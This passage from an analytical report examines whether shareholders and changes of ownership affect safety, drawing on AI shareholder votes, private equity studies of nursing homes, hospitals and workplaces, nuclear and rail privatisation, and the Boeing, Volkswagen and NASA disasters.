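| Meta | Oversight of data used in AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Amazon | Meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% |
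| Microsoft | Oversight of data used in AI | 13.4% | meets December 8 |
| Microsoft | Use of AI to find and produce oil and gas | 8.8% | meets December 8 |
| Apple | Ethical sourcing and use of AI data | 11.6% | no AI proposal |

Founders' extra votes at Alphabet and Meta obscure how much support shareholder proposals get from other investors. Insiders hold almost all of Alphabet's Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of its shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates them by assuming that every Class B share was voted with the board. The proposal on AI data got 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes, or 12.2%. Excluding the 8.36 billion Class B votes raises its support to 37.6%, support for the misinformation proposal from 9.3% to 28.6%, and support for the audit committee proposal from 3.7% to 11.5%. Meta's founder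 controls 60.8% of its votes, and a similar calculation there would put support for Meta's AI data proposal at about a quarter.

So outside investors alone would still have defeated all of these AI proposals. By the same estimate, 95.9% of Alphabet's outside votes favoured giving each share one vote, which suggests that investors will oppose the founders when they want to. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple don't give their founders extra votes, so founders' voting power can't explain the results there either.

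The proposals are a poor test of investors' views on catastrophe. None of those in the table asks a company to delay or withhold a dangerous model, and most ask only for a report. The data proposals at Alphabet and Meta came from a conservative advocacy group, the National Legal and Policy Center, and concern the unethical or improper use of outside data. An investor might vote against them because they seem badly written or unnecessary. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

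Enthusiasm for the technology may also explain part of the decline. Charles Radclyffe of EthicsGrade, which rates how companies govern technology, said in ESG Investor's *Governance Concerns Outstripped by AI Ambition* that several big investors had developed expectations about digital ethics between 2019 and 2023. Generative AI then "seemingly subdued investor concerns over the risks". At Apple, a request for more openness about AI won 37.5% of the vote in 2024, about three times the data proposal's share a year later, although the two asked for different things.

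Investors have given more support to proposals about identifiable victims. Two human rights proposals at Microsoft got 26.3% and 27.5% of the vote in December 2025, after protests over the Israeli military's use of its technology. Shareholders will vote on one of them again on December 8. The 56 investors behind it want to know whether Microsoft can tell if customers are misusing its AI and cloud services to violate human rights, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). They own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, a tiny fraction of the company. A supporter of the proposal says 56% of outside investors at Palantir, a data-analysis company, backed a similar request there.

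Some very large investors make requests of companies without putting them to a shareholder vote. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published a request that boards take responsibility for how their companies use AI, and that companies manage the risks and be open about how their systems work. These requests are reasonable for an investor with shares in thousands of companies, but a developer could meet them all and still release something dangerous, because they cover how a company makes decisions and don't limit the risk it may take.

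### Did investor campaigns reduce pollution?

Pollution offers a better test because economists can measure how companies responded to investor pressure. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) studies a campaign by New York City's pension funds to let shareholders nominate company directors. The funds targeted some companies because they saw them as environmentally risky, and others for different reasons. Plants owned by the companies targeted on environmental grounds later released less toxic pollution and less greenhouse gas than comparable plants. Those companies had spent more on pollution control, and lower production did not explain the improvement.

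Other companies may have reduced their own emissions by selling polluting plants. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2025), Duchin, Gao and Xu found that companies under environmental pressure tended to sell such plants to buyers under less pressure, and that the plants polluted about as much afterwards. The sellers' environmental ratings improved anyway. Together, the two studies suggest that investors can make a company install better equipment, but that a fall in one company's emissions doesn't prove that total pollution has fallen. In AI, a project that one developer dropped under pressure could also move to a private or foreign rival.

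Roe argues that campaigns like these also have a political limit. Many supporters of shareholder activism turned to it because they thought government was broken. Hart and Zingales, for example, wrote that if political change is difficult, "action at the corporate level is a reasonable substitute". Roe replies that whether it can be a substitute depends on why government has failed to act. If Congress is too dysfunctional to pass laws, it will also be unable to stop investors. But if an industry or a majority of voters blocked the law, they can turn against the investors as soon as the investors start to succeed.

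Roe thinks this happened with climate change. The oil companies and drivers who had prevented a carbon tax had no reason to accept similar pressure from BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager. States passed laws against environmentally motivated investing, and BlackRock cut back its support for environmental and social proposals. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock and two of its largest competitors, alleging they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. Universal owners who tried to slow several AI companies at once could face the same accusation.

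Roe points out that shareholder activism grew under a Republican president who opposed its aims and collapsed under a Democratic one who shared them, so changes of president don't explain the timing well. But it is harder to show that political opposition was the main cause of the collapse. The free-rider problem would have weakened the campaigns anyway, and fund managers may have lost interest for commercial reasons. The lesson for AI also depends on who opposes safety measures. A precaution that both parties support might survive where a climate campaign did not, and Roe accepts that modest, less visible campaigns could have lasted longer.

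Shareholders are losing opportunities to make proposals. They submitted 951 to American companies in 2025 and about 789 in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The SEC's staff have stopped judging whether companies may exclude proposals. Amazon tried to keep seven off its 2026 ballot, and Glass Lewis found that none went to a vote. In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that it never had the authority to make the rule. State law and each company's own rules would then decide whether shareholders could put proposals on the ballot. Microsoft has agreed to preserve that right through 2027, as Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

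## What happened to safety when ownership changed in other industries?

A company's safety record before and after a change of ownership gives some idea of how the new owners use their control. But this comparison can mislead, because safety in many industries improves over time anyway. Economists therefore compare the change at companies that got new owners with the change over the same years at similar companies that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fall by 3 per 100 workers in the first group and by 2 in the second, the estimated effect of the new owners is a fall of 1 per 100. This estimate is right only if injuries would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new owners. Nobody can check that directly, and it may not hold, because buyers don't choose companies at random.

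Several of the best studies concern private equity. A private equity fund raises money from outside investors and buys whole companies, mostly with debt that the companies must repay. It usually sells them after three to seven years, and its managers typically keep 20% of the gain. Unlike arm's-length investors, the managers help run the companies they buy, so they have the power to raise profits quickly as well as an unusually strong motive to do so.

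### Patients who cannot judge their care

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought between 2004 and 2015. To measure the effect of private equity ownership, they compared these homes with other for-profit homes, not with charities. Their data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

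A simple difference-in-differences comparison showed the death rate rising by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, after private equity firms bought nursing homes. But the homes' new patients were also healthier on arrival, with less dementia and less need for help with daily tasks, which could hide a decline in care. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used how far patients lived from each nursing home. People tend to pick a nursing home close to where they live, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill they are. Among patients who went to a private equity home because it was closer, the chance of dying was about 2 percentage points higher, an increase of 11%. That implies about 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years.

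Nursing assistants, who do most of the routine care, spent 3% less time per patient after a buyout. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle more of the medical treatment, and deaths rose by a smaller percentage among the sickest patients (8%) than among the others (14%). The homes' interest payments more than tripled. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's property for $6.1 billion, which gave its investors a substantial return but left the chain paying rent. HCR ManorCare went bankrupt in 2018.

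The 11% figure depends on the assumption that distance affects deaths only through the choice of home. Buyers also favoured larger, urban homes with lower ratings, so buyouts might have had a different effect at other homes. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that the homes were already getting worse before the buyouts, and the figure remained in the version they published in 2024. Earlier research found less evidence of harm. A study of five chains in Ohio that also used distance found little evidence of declining quality but did not measure deaths, and other researchers found that private equity homes did as well as other homes or better during the Covid-19 pandemic.

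The evidence on hospitals is more mixed. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar ones, using 4.8 million Medicare stays from the three years before and after each purchase. Harm that patients suffered in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals, or 4.6 more cases per 10,000 stays (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2). Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes inserted into large veins, rose by 37.7% even though the acquired hospitals placed 16.2% fewer of these lines.

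Deaths in these hospitals fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues think the hospitals may have admitted younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere. The change in patients is the study's main weakness, though younger patients would normally have fewer complications, not more.

Another study, *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, covered more than 21 million Medicare patients with five conditions. Private equity purchases were associated with a drop of 1.4 percentage points in heart attack patients' 30-day death rate, and with no significant change for the other four conditions. Heart attack deaths could drop even as patient falls and infections become more common. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) reports that private equity ownership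 cuts hospital staff by 11.6%, which could lead to more falls and infections, while a new owner might also buy better equipment for treating hearts. In Germany, *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* found that heart attack deaths fell after takeovers and that more of the hospitals ran a cardiac catheterisation laboratory.

The harm does not extend to all of medicine. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found that purchases of primary care practices did not meaningfully change how often patients were hospitalised. But a buyer can also hurt people by not treating them. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that after private equity bought hospitals, the share of their births covered by Medicaid, the public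 insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 12%.

### Injuries at work

Private equity seems to have made many workplaces safer. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) studied 1997–2007 buyouts of companies listed on American stock exchanges. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that never went through a buyout, from four years before the deal to four years after. In the main analysis, which covered workplaces with at least 100 employees, the annual injury rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 injuries per 100 employees, or 11–15%, relative to the comparison group.

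Employers record their own injuries, so a fall in recorded injuries could reflect underreporting. But government inspectors making surprise visits also became 9–12% less likely to find a violation, and 22–29% less likely to find a serious one. The companies also didn't achieve the fall simply by cutting dangerous jobs, since employment fell most at the safer workplaces. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. However, the buyers may have picked companies whose problems were easy to fix, and the sample includes only workplaces that the government surveyed both before and after the deal.

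The sellers in these deals were mostly scattered shareholders, and the buyers had the knowledge and power to change how a factory ran. An earlier version of the study, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), found no fall in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private. Among publicly traded companies, injuries fell more at those that many stock analysts had followed and whose big shareholders had traded often. This suggests that leaving the stock market relieved some pressure for quick profits, although Cohn and colleagues call this speculative. Injuries fell less when the buyout involved more debt.

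Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether workplace injuries are linked to pressure to meet profit forecasts. Analysts publish these forecasts for listed companies, and managers don't like to fall short. A company that only just meets its forecast is more likely than others to have strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel therefore compared injury rates at such companies with those at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably, using 35,350 annual workplace records from 868 companies. Their article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports that injury rates were 5–15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast. OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at those companies, compared with one in 27 at the others.

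The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and maintenance. This is a correlation, and no outside event determined which companies came under pressure. Companies that beat their forecasts comfortably had fewer injuries, which is evidence against the explanation that unusually busy years raised both profits and injuries. The sample excluded regulated industries, so it is a poor guide to nuclear plants.

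Analysts may also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analysts following them, especially those with weak unions and poor governance. Managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts took part. Analysts' scrutiny could therefore reduce injuries in general, even though injuries rise when a forecast is just within a company's reach.

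### Reactors and railways

Most American nuclear reactors used to belong to utilities, and regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs plus a profit. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half the reactors passed to independent producers that depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the transferred reactors with those that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the transfers.

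The transferred reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The reactors also ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associated deregulation and consolidation with a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of capacity used. Hausman thinks one motive explains both results. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses money quickly when it stops. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 of revenue each day it is shut. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost less from a shutdown.

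A later replication weakened the claim that safety improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns, and found a much smaller improvement. It was not statistically significant in data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest reading is that the sales did no visible damage and may have helped a little, though accidents are rare enough that a modest deterioration would have been hard to detect.

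Emergency shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety, because they cost the owner money as well as signaling danger. An owner could become very good at preventing them without spending anything to prevent accidents that are too rare to affect its plans. Hausman assumes that the recorded incidents rise and fall with the risk of disaster, which nobody could measure directly. Hausman also stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, because limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

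Britain's rail privatisation is a larger test, but it has no comparison group. From April 1994 the government split British Rail, the state railway, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, by Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk management, covers almost all fatal accidents from 1967 to 2003. British Rail had been getting safer for decades, so Evans extended its downward trend in accidents per train-kilometre past 1993 and compared the private railway with that. In a later review for the International Transport Forum covering Britain, Japan, North America and elsewhere, he found no evidence that restructuring had harmed safety, though there were few relevant studies.

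The extended trend is only a guess at what British Rail would have achieved, since new technology and public demands for more spending might have made it improve faster. The railway's later safety record is very good. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, reported that 2019 was the twelfth year in a row without a fatal train collision, derailment or overrun. But this record is weaker evidence for private ownership than it looks, because by then Network Rail, which had no private shareholders, had replaced Railtrack, the listed company that had owned the track.

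Railtrack's failure at Hatfield, north of London, also shows how the fear of losing revenue can make a company less safe. In October 2000 a train derailed there and four people died. A rail had broken after managers left it in place for months, knowing it was faulty. According to The Independent's *Who on earth would want to run the trains after this?*, they were reluctant to close the line for repairs because Railtrack would have had to compensate the train operators for cancellations and delays. An accident also costs a company revenue, but managers who think one is unlikely may keep going unless an inspector can make them stop.

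### Pollution and the type of owner

In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) compared different kinds of owner by their companies' greenhouse gas emissions, an externality that often costs money to cut. They linked American companies' accounts for 2007–2016 to environmental regulators' records, and controlled for industry, location, size and debt. Independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than comparable listed ones, and regulators penalised them less often. Companies owned by private equity polluted about as much as listed companies did.

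Shive and Forster mostly compared different companies rather than following the same ones through a change of owner, so their result is weaker evidence against financial investors of both kinds than it looks. Only 8.4% of the companies with emissions data were private and independent. The most common type of private energy company in the sample was a customer-owned cooperative, so the result may reflect cooperatives more than private ownership. Among listed companies, those in which mutual funds held more shares polluted less, while those under more pressure from profit announcements polluted more.

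Economic theory doesn't settle which kind of ownership should lead to the least pollution. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues, much as Hart and Zingales do, that cleaner production costs small shareholders little. If so, listed companies with many small owners should pollute less. But this assumes that those owners vote and that managers do what the owners want, and Shive and Forster's results suggest that this often doesn't happen.

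### When do profit and safety align?

Profit and safety seem to align when accidents stop a company's revenue, inspectors are strong and the harm is easy to see. They conflict when the victims can't judge the quality of what they get, as in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model of prisons. The table compares this explanation with the results.

| Setting | Does harm cost the owner revenue? | Can outsiders see the danger and act? | Result |
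|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes bought by private equity | Little, because public insurers pay by the day whatever the quality | Families rarely respond to published ratings | Deaths up 11% |
| Hospitals bought by private equity | Probably little for most complications | Patients can rarely judge the risk | Complications up 25%, heart attack deaths down |
| Reactors sold to independent producers | A lot | A strong regulator can close the plant | No visible harm, perhaps an improvement |
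| British railways after privatisation | A lot, but so do repairs | Crashes are obvious, faulty rails are not | No evidence of harm |
| Listed companies bought by private equity | Some | Workers and inspectors see many dangers | Injuries down 11–15% |
| Companies that just meet profit forecasts | Some | Workers and inspectors see many dangers | Injuries 5–15% higher |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Almost none | Regulators measure emissions but allow most of them | Private equity no better than listed companies |

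Reactors and nursing homes fit this explanation well, but an explanation built from a handful of cases will usually fit most of them, so differences within a single industry are a better test. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly at nursing homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, where income depended least on satisfying customers. They also cite research showing that private equity owners increased nursing staff where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Restaurants are another test, because inspectors check their hygiene and customers can easily eat elsewhere. Cohn and colleagues cite a study by Bernstein and Sheen which found that restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity buyouts.

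The explanation fits workplace injuries less well. Companies that just met their forecasts and companies that went through buyouts had similar dangers and the same national safety regulator, yet their injury rates moved in opposite directions. The difference seems to come from how far ahead the owners were looking and how closely they watched the workplace. The government inspected and rated nursing homes throughout, yet their compliance with care standards fell after the buyouts, which suggests that inspection alone is not enough. Inspectors also need the power to make neglect expensive, as nuclear regulators can by closing a plant.

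Visibility may be the hardest condition to meet. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, point out that regulators struggle to observe many of the decisions that make companies money. Their example is aggressive marketing of opioids, where the cost of addiction and overdoses can far exceed any legal penalty. A new owner could make such a company more profitable and more harmful without causing anything an inspector would record as an accident.

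### An accident that has never happened

All these studies count harm that occurs often enough to measure, so they provide little evidence about the worst accident a technology might cause. Suppose 50 reactors get new owners who double the chance of a meltdown, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 per reactor each year. Over the next ten years, the chance of at least one meltdown rises from about 5% to about 10%. There is still about a 90% chance of no meltdown, in which case a researcher could not tell from the record of meltdowns that the risk had doubled.

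Researchers therefore rely on smaller incidents as a guide. They have some basis for this in nuclear power, because engineers know many of the steps by which a fault could lead to a meltdown. When a technology's worst accident has never happened, nobody knows which small failures are warnings. AI companies lose customers when their products are unreliable, so investors have good reason to want more reliable products, and the reactor results suggest they might achieve this. But a reliable product may still be at risk of a rare disaster, and customers would have trouble detecting that risk.

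Transformative technologies may also lack the conditions that protected reactors. A reactor's owner loses money in a shutdown while the damage is still small, but the owner of a technology that fails catastrophically without warning has no such chance to learn. Hausman adds that an owner whose plant is about to close might skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect. A developer that is running out of money, or expects a rival to overtake it, could have a similar incentive to neglect safety.

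## Do the failures at Boeing, Volkswagen and NASA trace back to who was in control?

Disasters are too rare for statistics to be much use, but an inquiry into one can establish who knew of the danger beforehand and why nobody stopped it. Engineers at Boeing, Volkswagen and NASA all raised concerns before things went wrong, and very different people controlled the three organisations. Boeing's shares were spread among many investors. At Volkswagen, two related families and a German state held most of the votes, and workers had half the seats on the supervisory board. NASA is a government agency with no shareholders. These cases can show whether such a failure requires return-seeking investors, but not which kind of control fails most often, because all three were chosen for ending badly.

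### How Boeing built the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that would burn up to 15% less fuel. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that Boeing would probably respond with a completely new plane. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August 2011 Boeing had decided instead to put bigger engines on its old 737, which would be years quicker than designing a new plane. An analyst quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new plane.

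The new engines sat differently on the wings, and in some conditions they made the nose rise too far. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing met the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push a plane that was flying normally towards the ground, and could do so repeatedly. MCAS was originally designed to act only if the G-force was also high, but in 2016 Boeing changed it to work at low speeds on the sensor's reading alone.

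Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short course on a tablet computer, without expensive simulator training. In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

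A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, after a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. The same plane had nearly crashed the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the tail control. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it. In March 2019 another faulty sensor brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

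Some people at Boeing had foreseen the problem. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing employee who checked designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS could act on false data from a single faulty sensor.

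### What Boeing's directors knew

Some of Boeing's shareholders later sued its directors for failing to supervise safety. Under Delaware law, directors can breach their duty of loyalty by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most important risks to them, or by ignoring clear warnings. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, ruled that the shareholders could proceed against the board on both grounds. The case never went to trial, so the details below are the shareholders' allegations, which draw on Boeing's internal documents.

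No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for the safety of its planes, and the internal panel that dealt with safety complaints had no way of passing them to the board. When the directors approved the MAX in August 2011, none of them asked whether bigger engines would make the 737 less safe, according to three people who were there. They asked about the schedule, the choice of engine and the penalties in customers' contracts.

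After the first crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg told the directors that the MAX was safe. They first discussed the crash together almost four weeks later, on a call he described as optional. At their December meetings they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own. Yet soon after the crash the FAA had calculated that the existing fleet would suffer a fatal MCAS accident every two to three years unless Boeing fixed the software, and Boeing had reached a similar result in its own analysis. At that rate, there was an 11% to 17% chance of another crash within 132 days, the time that passed before the second one.

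Boeing's directors and executives settled the shareholders' lawsuit for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. The money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf.

### Did investors cause the crashes?

The strongest evidence against Boeing's investors is how the company spent its money. The economist William Lazonick calculated that between 2013 and 2019, a period that runs past the first crash, Boeing paid $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares. Buybacks return cash to investors and tend to raise the share price. Lazonick thinks this spending may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. The buybacks alone came to about six times the estimated saving from updating the 737 instead of designing a new plane, so Boeing could have afforded the new plane. It also cut costs on the MAX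 by trimming 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options for keeping to the schedule.

Many current and former employees trace these priorities to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to become Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

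But the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, according to the House committee. DuPont's pollution may have been profitable even after the penalties, whereas Boeing's shareholders would have been far better off if MCAS had compared the two sensors already on the plane, as Boeing later redesigned it to do. So the owners' interest in profit doesn't by itself explain the decision. They had delegated control to directors who weren't monitoring safety, and no single investor had much reason to monitor it instead. The New York State pension fund, which helped lead the lawsuit, owned about 0.2% of the company.

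The stock market didn't give much warning either. In November 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, but investors didn't punish the company heavily until after the second crash. Boeing's shares rose from $383 shortly before the first crash to $440 just before the second, while the American market as a whole fell slightly.

There are several rival explanations:

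- **Delegated certification.** The FAA lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 survey, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Four of them knew about the 10-second simulator test, and the House committee found no evidence that any had told the FAA.
- **Engineering error.** Boeing badly misjudged how quickly pilots would react, and did not classify MCAS as critical to safety. A draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had followed the rules, which suggests that the rules themselves were inadequate.
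- **Competition.** Airbus had forced Boeing to respond quickly, and a Boeing with different owners would have faced the same rival. Airbus had also put new engines on an old plane, so that choice was not reckless in itself.

These explanations are compatible with each other and with pressure from investors. The House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Democratic staff wrote its report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

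### Did the punishment work?

Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in August 2019. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal case over deceiving the FAA, although only $243.6 million of that was a penalty and most of the rest went to airlines as compensation. By then Boeing's directors had strong financial reasons to take safety seriously.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Factory workers had opened the panel to repair rivets and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had not documented the job, so nobody inspected it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) blamed Boeing's supervision of its factory workers and found that the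 FAA had failed to make the company fix a known problem with its records. A senior manager at the same factory, in Renton, Washington, had warned in 2018 that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing plane.

Even after losing $19 billion and creating a new board committee, Boeing did not make sure that mechanics recorded their work. Safety might have been worse without the loss and the committee, but the blowout is evidence against the idea that a company will learn from one very expensive accident how to prevent the next.

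Boeing's customers have mostly stayed. Xinhua's *Boeing narrows Q3 net loss as revenue rises 4 pct* (2026) reports that the airliner division had an operating loss of $697 million in the third quarter of 2026, but that Boeing's order backlog reached a record $745 billion, including more than 6,300 airliners. Airlines that want large jets have few alternatives, which weakens the threat of lost sales. The FAA has more power over Boeing than customers do. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that Boeing wants to raise 737 MAX output from 47 a month to 52 in 2027. Boeing has opened another production line, but it can't deliver planes from that line until it completes an FAA audit (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

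### Volkswagen had workers and a state on its board

Arm's-length investors had much less power at Volkswagen. In 2015, the Porsche and Piëch families controlled just over half the votes through a holding company, the state of Lower Saxony had 20%, and Qatar had 17%. The supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a German company's managers, had 20 members. Ten represented workers and two represented Lower Saxony, so the groups with the strongest interest in local jobs could together outvote the other eight members.

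Volkswagen wanted to become the world's biggest carmaker and hoped to win American customers with diesel cars. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Around 2006 its engineers realised that they couldn't make a diesel that met strict new American limits and still appealed to enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US in 2017, it accepted that some engineers had objected and that a manager had told them to carry on and not get caught.

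Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year before it admitted the cheating in September 2015. It had put the software in about 11 million cars. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned and denied wrongdoing. Volkswagen later disclosed that a memo about the American test results had gone into his weekend reading in May 2014, but said it did not know whether he had read the memo.

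Steven Barrett and colleagues at MIT and Harvard estimated that excess pollution from Volkswagen's cars in the United States between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. A later study estimated that excess pollution from the cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. These figures come from models of how pollution spreads and affects health, and nobody could identify the individual victims.

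No public evidence shows that the supervisory board knew about the cheating before it became public. Charles Elson and two other governance scholars argued in 2015 that the board was poorly placed to find out, because the workers and the state cared most about employment and the families dominated the rest. That may be right, but a more independent board could also have missed software that engineers had designed to fool experts. Daimler, whose shares were widely held, paid $1.5 billion in 2020 to settle similar American allegations, which it denied. (Workers had half the seats on its supervisory board too.)

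The workers on Volkswagen's board had a lot to lose from a scandal that cost the company more than €30 billion. But the employees who knew about the emissions-cheating software were engineers whose managers wanted the engine finished, and having colleagues on the board didn't give them a safe way to report it. One scandal is weak evidence of how worker directors perform in general.

### NASA had no shareholders

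The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. It was 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off.

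NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the objection and would probably have postponed the launch if they had. It also found that NASA was straining to meet an unrealistic schedule. The agency had promised 24 flights a year by 1990 but managed only nine in 1985.

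Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Investors were involved to some extent, since Thiokol was a listed company. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds "to accommodate a major customer". But that customer was NASA, a public agency whose own managers had pressed for the launch.

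In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for military images to check for damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, and another seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had in effect required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

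NASA was under pressure to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. NASA's budget had lost about 13% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. After Challenger, NASA had set up a new safety office, but the board found the office was not independent enough of the programmes it was supposed to check.

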